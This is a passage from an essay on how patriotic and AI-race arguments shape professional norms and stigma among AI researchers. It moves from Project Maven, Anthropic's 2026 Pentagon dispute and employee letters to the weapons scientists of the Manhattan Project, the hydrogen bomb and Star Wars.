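Sykes and Matza also described "the condemnation of the condemners", in which the offender calls his critics hypocrites or accuses them of spite. They thought it mattered little whether the accusation was fair, because either way it changed the subject. An engineer can do the same by replying that people who refuse defence work are naive, or are helping China. If enough people agree with her, those who refuse are disgraced instead, and criticising her becomes risky for her colleagues.

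The comparison is limited because AI research is legal, and a reason that deflects blame can still be a good one. Sykes and Matza thought these techniques sometimes failed, since many delinquents felt ashamed anyway. They added that some delinquents might be so cut off from law-abiding people that they needed no excuse. An AI researcher whose friends all work at AI companies may be in a similar position.

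In 1999 Ashforth and Kreiner, in *How can you do it?*, asked why people in "dirty work", meaning jobs that society regards as tainted, so often take pride in it. Their answer was that stigma draws workers together, and the group then develops ways to defend its self-respect:

- **Reframing** gives the work a better meaning. A weapons engineer might say that she prevents wars.
- **Recalibrating** changes the standard by which workers judge the tainted part. A small risk of catastrophe may seem acceptable next to the risk of Chinese domination.
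- **Refocusing** moves attention to parts of the job that nobody minds, such as solving hard mathematical problems.

Workers also make the flattering comparisons Bandura described and give less weight to what outsiders think. The race argument gives them an authoritarian rival to compare themselves with, and a reason to disregard critics who, in Aschenbrenner's account, don't understand what is coming.

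Managers help to build such defences. For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatised occupations. The managers reported teaching staff a positive view of the job, surrounding them with supportive people and confronting critics. AI executives who publish essays about democracy may be doing something similar for their staff, although they also write for policymakers in Washington, customers and investors.

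Patriotism can affect visibility too. Classified work is hidden from most colleagues, while a uniform or a medal makes service visible as an honour.

Ashforth and Kreiner studied people who already faced disapproval. AI companies' patriotic language isn't enough to show that their employees face it too, because the language also helps to win contracts. The cases below give better evidence, but they involve two different rules. Some critics object to AI researchers helping the military, while others object to anyone building an AI system that might escape human control. Patriotism could excuse breaking either rule, but the rule against helping the military is much older and more widely accepted among AI researchers.

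### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Google's part in it and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". Global News reported that Google had told the press its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* notes that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended the deal to worried staff at a company meeting.

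Google's defence resembled what Sykes and Matza called the denial of injury, the claim that nobody is being hurt. The employees rejected it because Google was helping with surveillance that could lead to someone's death. They also anticipated the excuse that rivals such as Microsoft and Amazon were taking part, answering that this "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (Common Dreams, 2018).

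Most of the letter was about Google's motto, values and reputation, and the employees warned that the contract would make it harder to recruit talented people. Academics extended the complaint to the whole profession. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* was written on behalf of people who study, teach and develop information technology. About a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

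Google's managers had seen the danger. In emails that the New York Times later published, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, advised colleagues preparing to announce the contract to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She knew how sensitive military AI was and wanted to make that part of the work less visible.

The protest worked, at least for a while. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) records that Google then published principles that ruled out AI weapons but still allowed other work for the military. The letter eventually had nearly 4,000 signatures, fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company employed. A small minority of a profession can therefore influence a company that needs some of them and fears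 bad publicity.

In 2018 the patriotic purpose of Project Maven gave its engineers little protection, because protesters objected to that purpose. But critics soon began attacking Google on patriotic grounds. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese army. Google denied working with that army. In July Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous" because he thought it was helping China's military but not America's. Thiel was publicly presenting the refusal of military work as a disgrace, and Palantir had benefited from Google's withdrawal by taking over work on Maven.

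### How the companies changed their rules

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but still forbade using its products to develop weapons or harm people. After the news site The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its work with a Pentagon research agency on securing software.

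OpenAI gave a fuller patriotic defence that October in a statement on national security, which argued that democracies should continue to lead in AI. In December it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. Some OpenAI employees objected in internal discussions.

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new principles in a blog post, where they described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Yet when Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes, and in July 2018 he signed a pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.

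This is the clearest example of a company using the race argument to replace a rule that its employees had won. But Google had other reasons to change. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had made many people in democracies think better of defence work, and that same year Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Trump had also just returned to office. The blog post shows which reason Google thought it could defend in public, but it doesn't establish why Google changed the rule.

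No protest on the scale of 2018 followed that year. Some employees may have accepted the argument, but others may have been afraid of losing their jobs. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed around 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. When an employer punishes protest, employees may stop penalizing colleagues who do military work, even if they still disapprove of it.

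In June 2025 the US Army commissioned Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, as reserve officers. Bosworth told the Wall Street Journal that people in Silicon Valley had kept a great deal of patriotism hidden and were now showing it. By 2025 a senior executive could wear the uniform in public, but if Bosworth was right, some engineers who supported the military in 2018 had stayed quiet because they expected their colleagues to disapprove.

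The commissions are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think, because they reflect the views of the industry's leaders, who gain most from good relations with Washington.

### What surveys have measured

Before the policy changes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 people who worked on AI in American industry about military work. It collected the answers in 2019, the year after the Maven protest, and published the results in 2020 as *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a title that quotes respondents with very different views. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative.

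The sample of 160 is small, so the margin of error on those percentages is about seven or eight points, ignoring any bias in who chose to reply. Even so, it is very unlikely that most of the people CSET was sampling opposed Pentagon work. The Google protest seemed to reflect the views of the profession, but it may have come from a large and active minority.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. About 17% of those contacted replied. About 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Because the questions were about other researchers' conduct, the survey came close to measuring a shared norm. That norm was strong against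 autonomous weapons but weak against other military work.

More recent evidence comes mostly from surveys of the public. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. RAND had found that most Americans consider leadership in AI important, so many people must want both a lead and rules that might reduce it. An engineer who defends fast development by saying that Americans want to win overstates the public's support for it.

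Neither Gallup nor RAND asked what people think of the engineers. CSET and Zhang's team asked researchers about kinds of work, but not about the reasons a colleague might give for doing it. A direct test would describe the same researcher to several groups of AI professionals, telling one group that she took the job for the money, another that she hoped to cure diseases, and another that she wanted to keep America ahead of China. Participants would then say whether they would hire her or work with her. No published study seems to have done this, so the protective effect of patriotism remains an inference.

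### When the government accused Anthropic

In 2026 the patriotic argument failed to protect Anthropic, the company that had made it in most detail. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and allowed the military to use its Claude models, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency.

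The Pentagon had a serious case, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Commanders could also reasonably worry that a supplier might object in the middle of a crisis. Karp and Zamiska make a similar argument when they ask engineers to serve the state.

On 26 February Amodei published a statement refusing the Pentagon's terms. He defended the refusal in patriotic language, writing that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He again ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, but he objected to autonomous weapons only because current AI was too unreliable to run them, and he thought they might one day be necessary for national defence.

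The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology "IMMEDIATELY", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government. She found that the stated reasons for the designation were probably "pretextual" and that the real motive was unlawful retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had earlier praised Anthropic as a partner and put it through rigorous security vetting. In Lin's account, officials moved to "brand it an adversary"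 only after the company publicly raised its concerns.

The judge also answered the government's best argument, writing that if the military was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she thought the measures were designed to punish the company. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the ruling as finding that disagreement with the government is not subversion.

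Lin's order was preliminary, based on what she thought Anthropic was likely to prove, and she delayed it for a week so that the government could appeal. The Pentagon had also relied on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in an appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

Patriotic language is unreliable protection because the people who use it don't decide who counts as loyal. Anthropic had called China an adversarial nation, campaigned for chip controls and supplied the military, but none of this helped once it said no to the government. Elected officials can persuade the public that they speak for the country more easily than a company can. A researcher who defends her job by saying that America needs it can lose that defence when the administration changes its mind.

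Other AI researchers reacted differently from the government. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in protest in March. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms raised its standing among many AI professionals. Their strong reaction fits the 2019 survey, in which lethal autonomous weapons were the only military use that most machine-learning researchers strongly opposed. Accusations of disloyalty did not stop people from defending a norm the profession had already settled on.

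### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, did not object to military work. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly on pre-training, and resigned on 8 September 2026 because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to think twice about their work, and perhaps to use the moment to demand different conditions. He was asking them to consider that building frontier AI might be wrong.

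Some years earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend tried to persuade Coxon to leave pre-training because it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon stayed. He worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if they needed to. His friend's disapproval was private and had no consequences for him, and he had a reason to think that dealing with the danger was someone else's responsibility.

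Coxon gave direct evidence of how the race argument works inside a company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help to justify pushing ahead. By his account, as summarised in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This reasoning is only partly patriotic, because an Anthropic engineer who fears OpenAI can't claim to be defending America from a foreign rival.

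The reaction of Coxon's former colleagues is harder to explain by stigma. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, wrote that the most senior employees were generally the most concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts. Neither man resigned. Hubinger defended Anthropic without mentioning China, saying that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe.

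If a gene-therapy researcher announced a one-in-ten chance that his laboratory would kill everybody, his colleagues would demand that he stop. Hubinger's colleagues mostly didn't, so belief in the danger has not produced a rule against the work. Some people outside the companies did object. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, condemned Anthropic in the title of his essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He is close to the profession but does not work at a frontier AI company.

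Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Supporters of rapid development called his resignation part of a plot to bring in regulations that would favour the largest companies. Jensen Huang praised his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. But Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and the people who had built AI with him mostly treated him with respect.

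Less than a week after the resignation, Trump posted about a conspiracy against AI and accused people who want to slow down of helping the enemy. This was the condemnation of the condemners on a national scale. It may have worked on some voters, but people at the AI companies kept warning about the danger under their own names.

### The employees' letter

The July petition Pacing the Frontier (2026), which called for international tools to slow AI development, is the strongest evidence that patriotic pressure has not silenced AI researchers. Its signatories wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but did not mention China.

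The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the day the letter appeared. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Coxon was one of them. Just under a quarter (267) signed anonymously, some perhaps because they feared their employers or the public. The other 867 gave their names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

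Signing the letter was therefore unlikely to hurt anyone's career. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic used the letter to repeat its support for such tools, and that OpenAI agreed the world might one day need to pace AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that even people who thought it was too early to slow down could sign, because the letter asked only for the ability to slow down later. Mowshowitz supports the letter and considers this a strength.

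More than a thousand people signed the July letter, which said that the industry might have to slow down. The letter criticised the conditions under which companies compete but blamed no person or company for taking part, so people could sign it without agreeing that working in the industry was wrong. Coxon's appeal to individual researchers came much closer to demanding stigma, and far fewer people have acted on it. Fortune (2026) counted the July letter and Coxon's departure among at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier AI companies since 2023.

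The letter may still help a norm develop. People who privately doubt a practice often stay silent because they think they are alone. Coxon said he heard colleagues express fears in private that executives toned down for the press. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. After July, every signatory knew that at least a thousand colleagues shared the worry, and knew that the others knew it too. A profession usually needs this kind of shared knowledge before it can enforce a rule.

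Some signatories also cited patriotic or democratic reasons for restraint, though the same loyalties can excuse racing to build advanced AI. Christian Ryan of Anthropic signed "as a foreign national" and described an American-backed effort as vital to "the liberties of the free world".

### Why the stigma is weak

Researchers who build frontier AI face little disapproval from one another, whatever the public thinks of them. The race argument may be part of the reason, but at least three other explanations each account for something that patriotism doesn't.

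Pay explains why researchers take jobs at frontier AI companies better than it explains why their colleagues don't object. The companies pay extremely well, and shares that vest over time give people a reason to stay. Axios noted that researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, and had presumably received their shares. University researchers earn far less and could criticise their former students for going to OpenAI, but few do, perhaps because they depend on the same companies for funding, computing power and jobs for their graduates.

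Many AI researchers also believe the technology will do a great deal of good. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 American AI experts, identified through conference programmes, and more than 5,000 members of the public. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases doesn't need competition with China as a reason to build it, and won't think badly of a colleague who builds it. Amodei's account of why he entered the field begins with medicine.

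The most important explanation is that researchers have no settled rule to break. They have no licence that a professional body could revoke. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, but it doesn't tell them which systems to leave unbuilt. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, supported a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. Most researchers now trying to build it have not accepted that rule.

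A researcher can also excuse her work without mentioning her country. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who works on making DeepSeek's models run efficiently, wrote that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates his explanation for continuing anyway. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies would still develop their models, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thought everyone should have cheap, open access to it. Because Liu fears a company more than a country, an engineer of any nationality could reason the same way.

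These explanations suggest that researchers might not need the race argument as an excuse, because their colleagues already accept the work. Patriotic arguments have played a larger role in military work, which there was a rule against. They accompanied the end of Google's ban on weapons work, but they did not persuade AI professionals that Anthropic should give in to the Pentagon.

In frontier AI development, the race argument is more likely to prevent a norm against building superintelligence from forming than to protect researchers from the disapproval such a norm would bring. When a researcher starts to think that nobody should build superintelligence yet, she soon hears that China will build it, and she may conclude that a rule binding only careful people would make matters worse. She then never turns her doubts into a demand on her colleagues. This effect would leave almost no trace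 in surveys or resignations, so it is difficult to test. The letter of July 2026 suggests that it is limited at best.

A rule against building superintelligence could still gain support, particularly if a serious accident convinced more researchers that nobody could control it. An engineer who cited China would then need the excuse. Nuclear physicists were in that position because they had to defend their work to colleagues who agreed with them about how destructive the weapon would be.

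## What weapons scientists did when rivalry was the reason

Scientists who built weapons in the twentieth century often did so because they believed a hostile government was building them too. Several later explained their decisions in essays, testimony or memoirs. Their accounts show how long rivalry kept motivating the work after the rival had stopped competing, and what happened to people who refused to take part.

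### A bomb to deter Hitler

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists in several countries saw that this might make a bomb possible. Joseph Rotblat, then working in Warsaw, had scruples about such research. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled consulting the head of his laboratory, Ludwik Wertenstein, who left the matter to his conscience. Rotblat moved to Liverpool in 1939. After the war began, he convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never thought the Allies should use it, even against Germany.

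This reason is narrower than the one in the race argument. Rotblat wanted to deny Hitler a monopoly, not to win one for his own side, so his reason would no longer apply if the Germans gave up. Most of his colleagues shared his fear. According to *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), virtually no scientist challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission and had fled the Nazis, was a rare exception. She refused to join the British team that went to America and stayed in Sweden.

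The threat of a German bomb was real in 1939, but it had shrunk by 1942, when the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Allies didn't learn this until late 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an American intelligence mission, read captured papers in Strasbourg. He later wrote that when he told an army officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb, the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

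Rotblat was by then at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and he had already had a similar shock. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not publish this until four decades later, but Groves had testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge.

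When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there then produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. He still had to promise not to tell anybody why he was going, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

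*Retrospective*, John Holdren's obituary of Joseph Rotblat, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat went on to work in medical physics, helped found the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. But he had promised to keep silent about his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues didn't hear them when they might have acted on them.

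### Why the others stayed

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they didn't leave too. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

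This is one man's impression, and he couldn't discuss the question freely after asking to leave. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, remembered it similarly. He testified that only when the bomb fell on Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

The project had started because of Germany, but it no longer depended on that reason, and the work itself had begun to produce new ones. On 28 December 1944, four days after Rotblat sailed, a government committee recommended that the United States develop hydrogen bombs after the war. It warned that an enemy with such weapons might decide a war in a single day. According to Galison and Bernstein, none of the Los Alamos scientists had expressed any moral or strategic doubts about investigating hydrogen bombs.

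### The warnings from Chicago

By 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their part and had more time to think about what the bomb would do to world politics. In June, seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a secret report on the subject. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said their compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly was the fear that Germany would build one and use it without scruple. Germany had since surrendered, and the scientists urged the government to show the bomb to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before considering an attack on Japan.

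Franck and colleagues called themselves a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They concluded that this knowledge obliged them to warn the government and propose ways to control the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner describes the AI researchers of San Francisco in nearly the same way but concludes that they must help America win.

They also doubted that a lead would keep America safe. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. They added that a rival afraid of being outgunned would have every reason to strike first. They thought all the great powers would want an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way. They argued that even someone pessimistic about agreements should want to keep the bomb secret for longer, because using it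 would start the race and shorten America's head start.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, drafted a petition that 69 colleagues in Chicago also signed. He wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on America, but that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. Szilard (1945) argued in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that America's lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint". In a letter accompanying an earlier draft, he wrote that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and that the scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

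Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to sign Leo Szilard's petition on the use of the atomic bomb. He told Szilard that scientists were not entitled to a special say in how the bomb was used just because they had happened to develop it. His position is more comfortable than Szilard's because, under it, scientists are responsible for doing the work but not for its consequences.

Truman probably never saw the petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, few people knew enough to consider signing it because Groves's rule was to tell workers only what their jobs required. Groves later looked for wrongdoing for which he could punish Szilard. Officials also drew up lists that rated each signatory "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that their purpose was retaliation. Most signatories went on to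 ordinary scientific careers.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians demanded a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, and might be a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

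The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, a better than even chance of working within five years. All eight members present nevertheless advised against an all-out effort to build it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviets did, because they feared it would become a weapon of genocide. They answered the race argument by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if the Soviets ever used a Super.

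The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted American restraint to depend on Soviet restraint. They suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Such a pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be confident that the weapon would work without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test.

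Opponents of the report also had good arguments. Senator Brien McMahon saw no moral difference between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. Galison and Bernstein add that the advisers never explained why most of them had supported work on the Super at a slower pace since 1947 but rejected it once the Soviets became a more serious rival. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, put the race argument to his colleague Henry Smyth in three written questions. Smyth answered yes to the first two, whether the Soviets could build the Super and whether they might try. The third was whether America could then accept not having it. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked whether America could accept the international situation it was partly responsible for.

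Truman sided with Strauss. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy, but there never was one.

The threat this time was real. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. He also recalled thinking of himself as a soldier in a scientific war. But the physicist Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct and that America did not need to go first. York had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory that the government founded in 1952 largely to speed up the Super. He thought America could have waited for a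 Soviet test and caught up quickly, while its atomic bombs kept it safe. If Sakharov and York were both right, Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have failed, but trying it would have done America little harm.

### Recruiting for the Super

Teller called physicists "back to the laboratories" in March 1950. He told them that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. But he and his allies had lobbied hard for the bomb in Washington.

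Many of the best physicists stayed away from work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe told Los Alamos that developing it was morally wrong and bad for national security. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, described Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'" and complained that physicists followed men like Oppenheimer and Bethe. The Princeton physicist John Wheeler wrote to Feynman in 1951 that he put the chance of war by September at 40% or more, but Feynman still declined. Since physicists wouldn't come to Los Alamos, Wheeler set up a bomb group at Princeton to bring the work to them.

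Supporters of the hydrogen bomb also faced disapproval. Harold Urey, who had discovered the heavy hydrogen it would use as fuel, spoke in favor of it once and then went quiet. He told an associate that he stopped because he did not want people to call him the bomb's father. His explanation is nearly direct evidence of professional stigma.

But the disapproval faded within two years. The Korean War broke out in June 1950, and Bethe reluctantly agreed to help, hoping to find that the bomb was impossible. Fermi had already gone to Los Alamos to work on the calculations. Then in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work. Oppenheimer, who later called it "technically sweet", supported it. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

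### What opposition cost Oppenheimer

Feynman and Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and suffered no obvious harm. People who used their influence against it fared worse. Conant lost the 1950 election for president of the National Academy of Sciences, and a chemist who favoured the bomb told the FBI he had helped defeat Conant. In December 1953 the AEC, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

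The charges against Oppenheimer covered his old connections with Communists and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in April 1954, the AEC's lawyer pressed him about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* gives the exchange in which he admitted, after some hedging, that the report had opposed the whole hydrogen bomb programme, not just a crash effort.

Two of the three members of the hearing board voted against restoring Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes their finding that his views "undoubtedly had an adverse effect on recruitment of scientists". They thought the hydrogen bomb programme would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. They accepted that he was loyal and had not refused to cooperate, but found his conduct "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt".

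The AEC's commissioners voted four to one in June not to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. In its published decision, the majority relied on his associations and what it called defects of character, and denied attaching importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Smyth, the lone dissenter, wrote that the most important allegations concerned that debate and that the evidence did not support them. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but thought the real question was the meaning of loyalty, and by his own definition he judged Oppenheimer disloyal.

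*Oppenheimer Repercussions*, in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, describes a general feeling among scientists that such narrow security rules could weaken the country by driving away able people. Scientists also punished Teller, who had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands other than Oppenheimer's. At Los Alamos that summer, his old friend Robert Christy refused to shake his hand. Physicists had mostly forgiven Teller for building the hydrogen bomb, but many never forgave him for testifying against a colleague. The government did not void the decision against Oppenheimer until 2022.

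### How designers at Livermore saw their work

By the 1980s weapons design was a settled career. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, lived among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had expected hawks, but found churchgoers, liberals and people who had opposed the Vietnam War. Most had thought about the ethics of their job and concluded that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent their use. Some considered their work more ethical than designing conventional weapons, because armies do use those.

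Gusterson thought that people acquired this belief partly by joining the laboratory. New employees waited months for a clearance, learned to keep secrets from their families, and earned respect by taking part in nuclear tests. They seldom argued about ethics at work, because colleagues treated it as a private matter. Police arrested more than a thousand protesters at the laboratory's gates on one day in June 1982, but the protesters were outsiders and seem to have changed few minds inside.

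Patriotism was a less prominent motive than one might expect, and recruits often came for the physics, the equipment and freedom from chasing university grants. An essay on the disarmament site Waging Peace claims that the vast majority of weapons scientists have no national security motive at all and were attracted by the prospect of rapid advancement. That is hard to reconcile with Gusterson's interviews, in which deterrence was an important justification even for people who had joined for other reasons.

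The Soviet arsenal was real, but Livermore kept operating after the Soviet Union collapsed. After American nuclear testing ended in 1992, the laboratory turned to maintaining existing weapons and working on other dangers. Employees with doubts could leave for universities or industry, but dissenting from inside was riskier. In 1985 Roy Woodruff resigned as head of weapons design because the director would not let him correct Teller's exaggerated claims to Washington about an X-ray laser. He ended up in a small office that colleagues called "Gorky West", after the Russian city to which the Soviet government had exiled Sakharov.

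### The Star Wars pledge

The laser was for Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. In March 1983 Reagan asked the scientists who "gave us nuclear weapons" to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". It was a patriotic appeal for a defensive weapon against a rival with thousands of warheads, and the Pentagon offered universities money for the research.

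In 1985 physicists at Illinois and Cornell began circulating pledges neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments. They didn't deny the Soviet threat, but they thought the missile defense system would not work as promised and would provoke the Soviets to build more missiles, so they could refuse the money for the country's sake. In 1987 an expert panel of the American Physical Society supported part of their case, reporting that it would take at least a decade of research to find out whether beam weapons could be effective.

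Many of the signatories risked little by making the pledge. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, said in 1986 that he was free not to fund scientists who criticised its projects, but most signatories had other grants, and the professors among them often had tenure. Some would never have applied for the money they had pledged to refuse. The pledge still showed younger colleagues what senior scientists thought of the work.

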